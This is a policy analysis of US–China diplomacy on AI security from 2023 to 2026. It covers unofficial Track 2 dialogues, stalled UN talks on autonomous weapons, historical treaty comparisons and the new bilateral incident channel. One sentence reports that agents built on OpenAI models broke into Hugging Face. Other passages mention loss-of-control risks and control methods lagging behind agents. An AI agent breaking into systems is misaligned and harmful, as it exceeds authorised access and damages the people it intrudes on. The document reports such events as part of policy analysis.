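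Their main safeguard is a careful choice of topics. Participants can compare regulations, discuss red lines, and review published research on how AI systems fail. Guest and Williams prefer technical subjects that do little to make a model more capable, such as preventing accidents when many AI systems interact. They would discuss ways of stopping the spread of dangerous AI only where knowing the details does not help anyone evade them. However, these rules would keep unreleased models out of the discussion, even though those models may provide the best evidence of danger.

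Guest and Williams don't discuss spying, and a good agenda offers little protection against it. The former official in DefenseScoop assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. The official was happy with this because an intelligence report would get the Americans' message to Beijing faster, but any mistakes they made would reach Beijing just as fast.

Joint research raises further risks, because the partners may have to share equipment as well as ideas. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four dangers. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival to catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm. They apply these to four areas of work:

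| Area | Why rivals might work on it together | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems or data centres | Both sides are likelier to trust a method they built together | Inspectors learn about chips or security; a partner builds in a hidden flaw |
| Shared protocols, such as definitions of an AI incident | They mostly write down what both sides already know | States push for standards that suit themselves |
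| Infrastructure, such as software tools and shared computers | It saves money and makes research compatible | A partner uses the computers to build something harmful |
| Evaluations of what models can do | Each country can use the other's results | Testers reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model |

They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas, though they assessed only the risks of each and left the benefits to later work. Scientists at a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice also recommended research on verification. Evaluations are among the harder areas, yet Siddiqui and colleagues want the governments to discuss testing models for dangerous capabilities. The two recommendations are compatible if officials, who can decide which secrets to share, handle the sensitive tests. Siddiqui was a lead author of both studies and works for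 the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues, so neither study is an independent assessment of whether talks are worthwhile.

### Did the talks prepare official agreements?

The participants' proudest claim is that their dialogue found agreement on keeping nuclear use under human control. Kahl said this at the Brookings webinar in January 2025, two months after Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle. Schneider recalled that even the first scenarios had included AI and nuclear use. The subject very probably came up, but these are participants' own accounts, and they don't show that either government got the idea from the dialogue.

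Little in the written record supports the claim. Tsinghua CISS did not mention nuclear weapons when it listed the dialogue's points of consensus in April 2024, seven months before the presidents' statement. The teams may have kept such a sensitive subject private, but the statement has other possible explanations. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a 2026 newsletter article, attributes it to the official talks in Geneva, and Kimmel also writes that the governments themselves took up nuclear command and control in 2024. The idea may even have come into the dialogue from government, since Kahl joined from the Pentagon. A dated memo from an official who had heard the proposal from a participant would help settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

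A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without Track 2, AI probably wouldn't have been among the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. Officials, this person said, needed to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, but both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at an international summit in Britain earlier that month, so their officials had other reasons to feel comfortable.

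The evidence that officials were listening is better. The American team met Pentagon policy and technology staff before going to Thailand, and planned to meet them again afterwards. Ideas from the talks could reach policy through such meetings, but this doesn't show that the Pentagon adopted any.

Unofficial talks did not help the diplomats agree on something as basic as the agenda for the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held nine rounds by then, and the experts may have learned about each other's thinking. Yet Ryan Hass, a member of the American team, told Brookings that the official meeting was "shambolic", because the two governments arrived with different expectations about what it would cover.

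The events of 2026 fit the participants' account more closely. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new official talks would aim to keep powerful models from non-state actors, which was also the subject of that year's essays. The incident channel the governments announced in September also resembles Chan's third proposal. But the experts and the officials could have been reacting to the same news. Just before the visit, a leading Chinese think tank cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of how quickly AI was advancing.

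### Who is in the room

R. David Edelman makes a more modest case for the talks. In the Brookings interview, he said people in government don't have time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every element". Outsiders do, he said, and they can propose more creative ideas that governments are free to disown. He added that Track 2 can never claim more access than Track 1. His account fits the evidence better than the claims of credit do. Somebody still has to bring the ideas to officials, and the former official in DefenseScoop described sharing them "over a beer" with old colleagues.

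The Chinese participants have connections too, though it is hard to tell how close those connections are. Besides the retired colonels, the CISS team included "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Xiao told the 2025 webinar that think tanks should go ahead and prepare, since the governments might not yet be ready to discuss AI and security directly. This suggests that Xiao has room to explore ideas, but within limits set by others.

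Their published views are mostly close to Beijing's. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao criticises Washington for treating AI as a race, and Sun Chenghao insists that cooperation would not mean two powers jointly ruling AI. Sun also says that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and that the two countries should look for specific red lines instead. His position is more detailed than the presidents' statement. Americans can probably learn from such people what Beijing might accept, but should be more cautious about treating their agreement as independent support for an idea.

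The teams also have real differences. Hass said in the webinar that the Chinese were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across most mental tasks. Dong Ting of CISS attributed this partly to philosophy and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical products. Disagreement about whether such systems are coming would make it harder to plan for losing control of one.

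Few of the people who build AI models seem to take part. The CISS team's 2024 list names nobody from an AI company. However, Meserole, on the American side, now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and some company figures signed the scientists' Beijing statement. Without developers, experts can agree on safeguards that prove impractical, and companies would have to carry out most of Chan's guidelines. But developers know the most about unreleased models, so their presence increases the risk of leaks. Guest and Williams note that companies may therefore be reluctant to let staff attend.

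Companies may be easier to bring together on a subject that involves fewer secrets. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest the labelling of AI-generated images and text, which both governments and many companies already support. American firms have an industry coalition for this, which could admit Chinese companies or open a separate dialogue with them.

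## Why are multilateral talks on AI slow, and when have such talks been fast?

The longest-running official talks on an AI security problem are about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties include China, Russia and the United States. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for another two years, but left open whether the result will be binding.

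Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, is quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) as saying, "Diplomats are very slow." But after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. Whether Washington and Beijing would save time by going around the UN depends on what makes UN talks slow and whether talks between two states would have the same problem.

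### Where the time goes

The convention's parties decide by consensus. A UN legal opinion quoted in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) defines consensus as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One government can therefore block the other 127, even over a purely procedural matter. In March 2022 Russia's delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia refused to adopt the agenda. The experts lost two of their five days and spent the other three in informal sessions with no official standing. When they met again in July, they argued about how their report should describe the March meeting.

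The rule also affects what the majority writes, since every draft has to satisfy the most reluctant government. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that most countries supported the draft in the last week of the experts' work in September 2026, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. Austria's delegate later complained that important paragraphs had been removed.

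It also took the parties until September 2026, more than twelve years after their first meeting, to agree on a common description of autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a remotely operated drone may leave every decision to its operator, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Each government also has a reason to favor a definition that permits its own weapons. In a 2018 paper, China proposed one that covered only weapons nobody could switch off once started.

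Diplomats can do only what their governments have told them to do, and the parties have changed these instructions slowly:

| Year | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| 2013 | An informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions" |
| 2016 | A formal group of governmental experts |
| 2021 | The group should "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | The group should formulate "elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature |
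| 2026 | The group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 |

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the first of these mandates, which led to three years of informal meetings. Since 2021 the parties have moved from elaborating "possible measures" to "an instrument". They have never told the group to negotiate a treaty, so a delegation can discuss drafts for years without having to decide what it would give up for one.

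The group doesn't meet often, either. It had 30 days of formal meetings from 2024 to 2026, with informal consultations in between, according to its chair, Robert in den Bosch, in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. When Germany proposed 20 days of meetings for 2023, Russia and a few others objected. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. The parties take their largest decisions at review conferences, which are held every five years.

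Finally, countries have to ratify a treaty after they agree on it. A new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and binds only those states that accept it. Other treaties are much harder to bring into force. The UN General Assembly adopted a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but the ban can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. China and the United States signed but never ratified it, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

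### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counted 130 countries in favour of such rules, and more than 95 said so at the conference.

The opponents were fewer but better armed. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main ones. The United States preferred guidelines, arguing that existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how humans should control the weapons. Austria replied that this would produce many national interpretations of the same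 law. The International Committee of the Red Cross added that the weapons' effects are hard to predict and limit, which makes it hard to follow existing rules on protecting civilians.

Some countries' positions are less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China, Iran, Ukraine and other European states as willing to have a new protocol. It also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among those that resisted binding law, so Europe was probably divided. In September, China's delegate had been cautious, supporting the development of rules within the convention but not asking for a treaty.

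The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) official, gave his personal view in Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. He said that Russia blocked the opening session and that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The whole week was therefore informal, and the parties could not carry out the review they had come for.

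NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The United States also told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia, the other main opponent, of filibustering, but thought the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept.

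States reached the compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Rauf said Russia had insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions". SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, had expected states to choose at the end of 2026 between extending, adapting and replacing the talks, and they chose mainly to extend them.

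Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while one campaigner called it a "nothing burger". The best evidence for Nakamitsu's view is the September text, which requires human judgement and control, sets out ways to reduce risks during a weapon's life, and deals with responsibility when something goes wrong. Human Rights Watch predicted in 2022 that the convention would at best produce a weak voluntary commitment. It may still prove right about the rules' legal force, but it underestimated how much substance the parties could agree on.

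This is also the main argument for consensus. In den Bosch told the parties that their agreed report showed the value of a forum where states with different capabilities and legal approaches deal with each other directly. Russia praised the forum in September, and it has an obvious reason to do so because it has a veto there, but Britain praised it too. A rule that Russia and the United States have accepted is also more likely to affect their armies than one they voted against.

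### What a vote of 163 states can do

A month before the conference, 163 states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against it came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). These states could not block the resolution because the committee decides by majority.

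However, such a resolution does not oblige anyone to negotiate. As Computer Weekly explains, General Assembly resolutions express opinions, and only the Security Council can pass binding ones. The committee also has more members than the convention, so some of the 163 states had no vote in Geneva. On the last day there, Egypt's delegates shouted at the chair after the conference had shut several non-members out of the negotiations.

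Large majorities have voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons for years, but this has not changed the position of the states that oppose a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded 164 votes in favour of a resolution in 2023. Stop Killer Robots recorded 161 in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and 156 in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The request has changed, and the 2025 resolution asked only for the experts to finish their text with a view to future negotiations.

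Besides passing resolutions, the treaty's supporters could have proposed a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention. Any party can do this, and if a majority agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots put that majority at 65 and counted 66 parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, so on paper the supporters had enough support to start without Russia or the United States.

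The conference ended without such a step. The 66 states that were ready to negotiate were not necessarily ready to begin despite American and Russian objections, and some probably wanted both countries in the talks. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the original convention. They adopted the convention by consensus, so Russia could argue that it could still veto a protocol at the end of the talks.

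### The UN's dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN's newer work on AI faces fewer vetoes because it doesn't try to negotiate rules. After a commitment in 2024, the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments exchange views, and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives them evidence to discuss.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it was the first AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, and it also admitted companies, academics and civil society. Security was only part of one of its four themes. In the consultations beforehand, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked building countries' ability to use AI first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States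 sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

The Dialogue's second session will be held in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third. The panel has a three-year term. Its 40 members come from every region, and its chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's first report found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, the tasks will become roughly three to six times longer between the Dialogue's first and second sessions.

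The chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel can therefore warn governments of a growing danger but not advise them how to respond. The Dialogue gives governments somewhere to discuss the panel's findings, but it has no power to inspect a model or order a country to report an accident.

Experts at a closed seminar later that month disagreed about how useful the Dialogue had been. Some saw it as the first real chance for governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America to influence AI policy, while others found it abstract. Tanner and colleagues report that the participants doubted the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on particular problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. These were anonymous opinions from one seminar, but they suggest that a bilateral channel might help the UN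 as well as bypass it.

### Why states choose looser agreements

Governments in a hurry have long been able to make informal agreements instead of treaties. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson writes that governments use them because they are quicker to reach, are easier to change, need no ratification, and attract less attention. He discusses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, settled in days by exchanging messages. The bargain included a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Kennedy could hardly have put that promise in a treaty, because the Senate would have had to approve it.

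Lipson recognised that agreements made this quickly are less reliable. A government that signs and ratifies a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on it, which gives others more reason to rely on its word. Governments make informal promises more easily partly because they can abandon them more easily. A quick understanding on AI between two presidents would have the same weakness, and the next president might not know all of its terms.

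Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal apply a similar argument to organisations in *Organization without delegation* (2013). They describe bodies that have a shared purpose and regular meetings but no founding treaty or permanent staff, such as the G7, the club of large industrial democracies. Governments use such bodies when they want to move quickly, keep information among themselves and stay in control. They are more likely to choose a formal organisation when they need staff to carry out routine work, or want commitments that are hard to escape.

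At the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, the leaders had lunch with the heads of several AI companies and adopted nine declarations in three days. But their texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI, which had been updated only the month before. The G7 has no permanent staff, so it depends on its members to remember what they have already agreed.

A formal organisation can also start quickly if only willing countries join. China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to create it about a year later. Speakers at the July seminar said it had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments. Agreement is quicker when countries that would object are absent and members commit to little.

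### Chernobyl, blinding lasers and landmines

Multilateral talks moved quickly after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. That July, the IAEA gathered government experts in Vienna, who drafted a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in under four weeks. The agency's members adopted it by consensus on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. The experts had fewer days of formal meetings than the autonomous weapons group had between 2024 and 2026, but their meetings were back to back and they had been instructed to finish.

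The negotiators had several advantages. They could build on guidelines the IAEA had published in 1985. They also had the support of the Soviet government, which had the most to be embarrassed about, because Gorbachev had called for an early warning system in May. The obligation was also limited. A country must warn others if an accident could send dangerous radiation across a border, but it does not have to close a reactor, and it may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

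Blinding lasers are a closer comparison with autonomous weapons, because the parties to the same convention banned them under the same consensus rule. Sweden had pressed for restrictions since the 1980s, and the United States had resisted. On 1 September 1995 the Pentagon changed its policy to oppose lasers designed to blind people permanently. The parties adopted the ban six weeks later, on 13 October. Years of earlier work made this possible, but the final stage was quick because a major power had changed its position.

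The landmine ban went ahead without the major powers. A review conference of the convention ended in May 1996 with tighter limits on mines but no ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo in less than three weeks, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, failed to get them and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

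| | How states decided | What the major powers wanted | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | Consensus | Both superpowers were willing | Five months from the accident |
| Blinding lasers | Consensus | The US dropped its resistance in September 1995 | Six weeks from the US change of policy |
| Landmines | Two-thirds vote if needed | The US, Russia and China stayed out | Fourteen months from Canada's invitation |
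| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Russia and the US oppose binding rules | No treaty after more than twelve years |

The number of states explains little of the slowness. Dozens of governments negotiated the Chernobyl convention and the landmine treaty, and both talks moved quickly. More participants mean more speeches and more interests to satisfy, but that seems to add weeks or months rather than a decade.

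The consensus rule matters more, though mainly when a powerful state refuses to agree. Governments moved quickly under consensus in 1986 and 1995, when no major power blocked agreement. In the landmine talks, the possibility of a vote kept the United States from weakening or delaying the treaty. Human Rights Watch wants to use the same method for autonomous weapons, and points to similar processes that produced bans on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Its arms adviser Bonnie Docherty, who worked on both treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

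She may well be right about the time. But Human Rights Watch itself lists a common purpose among the reasons these processes succeeded, and the participants shared one largely because states that wanted to keep the weapons were absent. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty. By early 2026, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) had left it so that they could use mines again.

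Four cases are too few to settle the question, and the tasks were not equally hard. States sacrifice little by warning a neighbour about radiation, and no army depended on blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons are already spreading on the battlefield, so the major powers would sacrifice far more by giving them up or limiting them. Their unwillingness still looks like the main cause of the delay, and the consensus rule lets them hold up everyone else.

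Outvoting the largest powers would help less with frontier models than it did with landmines. Many countries made or used mines, so a ban could do a lot of good even if the countries with the largest armies didn't join. The UN panel found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A treaty that both ignored would not cover most of the machines that train the leading models.

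Russia would have no veto in talks between Washington and Beijing. That would not have been enough to produce binding rules on autonomous weapons, because the United States was among the governments that refused them. But when both countries want the same thing on AI security, such as keeping powerful models away from terrorists, leaving out the other 191 UN members could save a lot of time.

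## How fast has the official US–China channel on AI moved?

American and Chinese leaders held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. Their officials met in Geneva six months later, and after another six months the presidents issued a short statement on nuclear weapons. The talks then stopped for a year and a half. After the two governments returned to the subject in 2026, they agreed on a new dialogue within weeks and on an incident channel within months. They have still said much more about how they will communicate than about what either of them will do.

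### From Woodside to Lima

At Woodside, President Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced that Beijing and Washington needed an emergency link for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The leaders authorised official talks for the following year.

Officials held those talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each government published its own account instead of a joint statement, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article, summarises both. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both governments wanted to keep talking and later agreed to a second round, but it had not taken place when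 Asia Society reviewed the record in mid-2026.

Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had come with high hopes, but that the Chinese treated their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Readers of the official accounts could infer that the governments disagreed, but not that the Chinese had so little interest in the Americans' main subject.

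Presidents Biden and Xi made more progress that November in Lima, at the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC), where they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time American and Chinese leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement "a breaking of the seal".

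The wording the White House published is narrower than some reports suggest. Under it, AI could still detect an incoming missile and recommend a response, provided that a human made the decision. The Los Angeles Times describes a broader accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would probably rule out its use in early-warning systems too. The published wording also doesn't require either government to show the other how it keeps humans in control.

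### Why did Geneva go badly?

Whether the Geneva meeting failed depends partly on what people expected of it. Geopolitechs treats it as preparation for later talks, and counts a calm discussion between two rivals as progress. The Americans had wanted more, and they and others have since given several explanations for their disappointment.

Ryan Hass, who called the meeting shambolic, blamed the governments' different expectations about what it would cover. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. They say the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. They worry this could happen again, because of a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior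 leaders, to the next talks.

Asia Society, by contrast, says that diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the talks for the American side, and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva.

The two accounts may well describe the same people. Chhabra was the Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, also took part. These men knew far more about technology than an ordinary diplomat does, but making technology policy is a different skill from testing a frontier model. Some of their junior colleagues, whom neither account names, may have known how to test one.

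The Chinese team was also more varied than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led it, but according to Geopolitechs, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the main economic planning agency also took part. The Chinese government included its complaint about American restrictions in its published account, so its delegates had probably planned to raise the subject and would have done so even with more engineers on the team.

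China's choice of a regional department to lead the talks, rather than its arms control or technology officials, reflects what it wanted from them. Geopolitechs argues that Beijing saw the AI dialogue as one way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had been. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If that is right, the delegations were mismatched mostly because of the different expectations Hass described.

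Sullivan thinks the Chinese were suspicious from the start. He told the Los Angeles Times that they "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also said that they found the idea of losing control of AI rather abstract, because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical uses. A suspicious government might still talk if it worried about the danger and the terms looked fair, but one that sees no danger has little reason to talk at all. Remler doubts that China was ever as uninterested in the most advanced AI as it claimed. He thinks it simply fell behind, and says some of its leading developers have admitted that they may never catch up.

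Events in 2026 suggest that China's interest could grow while its suspicion remained. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, a Reuters report of 4 September, notes that China's internet regulator had just warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks", the subject Chinese delegates had brushed aside in Geneva. The same week, a blog linked to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the new talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on China anyway.

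Suspicion and conflicting aims therefore seem to explain most of what went wrong at the Geneva meeting. A better agenda might have exposed the problem beforehand, but it could not have given the two governments the same reason for meeting. Sullivan and Remler were explaining a disappointing result of their own administration, and a Chinese delegate might describe the meeting differently.

### Eighteen months without talks

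Neither the Geneva channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of American administration in January 2025. Asia Society thinks this was primarily because the people running the talks did not come from institutions with technical ability and authority over frontier models. Such an institution might have kept up contacts with China across administrations.

Sullivan gives a simpler reason. He says he told the incoming Trump team that they should continue the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

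The history of the US government's testing body fits his explanation better. The US AI Safety Institute survived the change of administration as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government. But its survival and expertise did not revive talks the White House had no interest in. CAISI was also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he started.

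Between the Lima statement and the next summit that dealt with AI, the two governments argued about chips and computing power. At the rate the UN's scientific panel estimated, the software tasks that AI agents could handle became six to twenty-three times longer over that period.

Anthropic revived the subject on 7 April 2026, when it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations use Mythos to protect their own systems. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, none of these organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

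Both governments now had a reason to talk. Chinese organisations could not use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, while American officials worried that a Chinese company would soon build a model as good at hacking. Sullivan said American attitudes had changed within weeks, but Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. President Trump discussed AI with Xi that week.

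### Beijing, New York and Washington

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said they had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

The Americans were much vaguer. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, presents the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Two days later the White House had still not formally announced an AI dialogue, and Asia Society had seen no American statement when it published its analysis. Liu (2026), comparing the two governments' accounts of the summit for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine.

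The Americans commented on AI only on television. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in an interview of keeping powerful models from non-state actors and promised a "protocol" on best practices. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, then added that "we want to have some guardrails". The Chinese spokesman confirmed the dialogue but did not mention Bessent's aim, so the two governments had publicly agreed to talk but not on the purpose of the talks.

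The United States and China took four months to arrange the talks. In early September, two people briefed on the plans told Reuters that officials would meet in the middle of the month. These would be the first official talks solely on AI since Trump returned to office. A Treasury spokesperson said only that the two sides "may meet in October".

According to Chen, the Americans had suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent cyberattacks. They also wanted to complain about distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the output of a more expensive one. The Chinese were worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. They had some reason to worry, since agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, another American AI company, in July.

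One of Chen's sources said that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, had been sounding out Chinese counterparts about the American proposals. This is a more direct example of unofficial contacts helping to prepare for official talks than the claims about the Lima statement, although it rests on one anonymous source.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade until its last sentence, which says only that the teams discussed AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that Bessent concentrated on creating an incident channel during that weekend's meetings. Reuters had described talks on AI alone. If its sources meant the New York meeting, the talks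 ended up covering trade as well.

The presidents then met in Washington. They seemed to agree on little, judging by the headline of The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026), in which Xi urges safeguards and Trump resists curbs. But on the night of 25 September the White House announced the incident channel and an AI dialogue, and this time the Chinese government published the same commitments within hours. The dialogue's "next" meeting was due by November, which suggests that the two governments counted the New York talks as the first.

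Neither government gave many details. The Chinese statement was one page long, according to *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

The governments also differed about what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI" in its own account of the agreement, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows, and Chinese state media still used "AI" in English in November. The choice of name hardly matters, but anyone could check this American claim about a joint agreement, and Chinese official usage did not support it.

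### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent said the two sides would advance the new dialogue at the next summit, in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to work on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of another APEC summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone, although it describes some other points as agreed by both sides. It does not mention the military use of AI, the incident channel or the new dialogue.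 The United States had not published its own account by the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The presidents did agree to a written text that day, together with Vladimir Putin of Russia. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, although the leaders could have used it to repeat the Lima commitment on human control or extend that commitment to Russia.

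The summit's best-known result comes from an interview Bessent gave CNBC on 20 November, after returning to Washington. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both remarks.

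A rule about any military decision would require a human to take part each time an AI system chose a target. That would go well beyond what the United States would accept at that same week's autonomous weapons conference in Geneva, where its diplomats were resisting binding rules. A rule about launching major operations would be much easier to keep, because a general could approve an attack in the morning and let machines pick the targets for the rest of the day. Being "involved" could also mean anything from making the decision to watching it on a screen.

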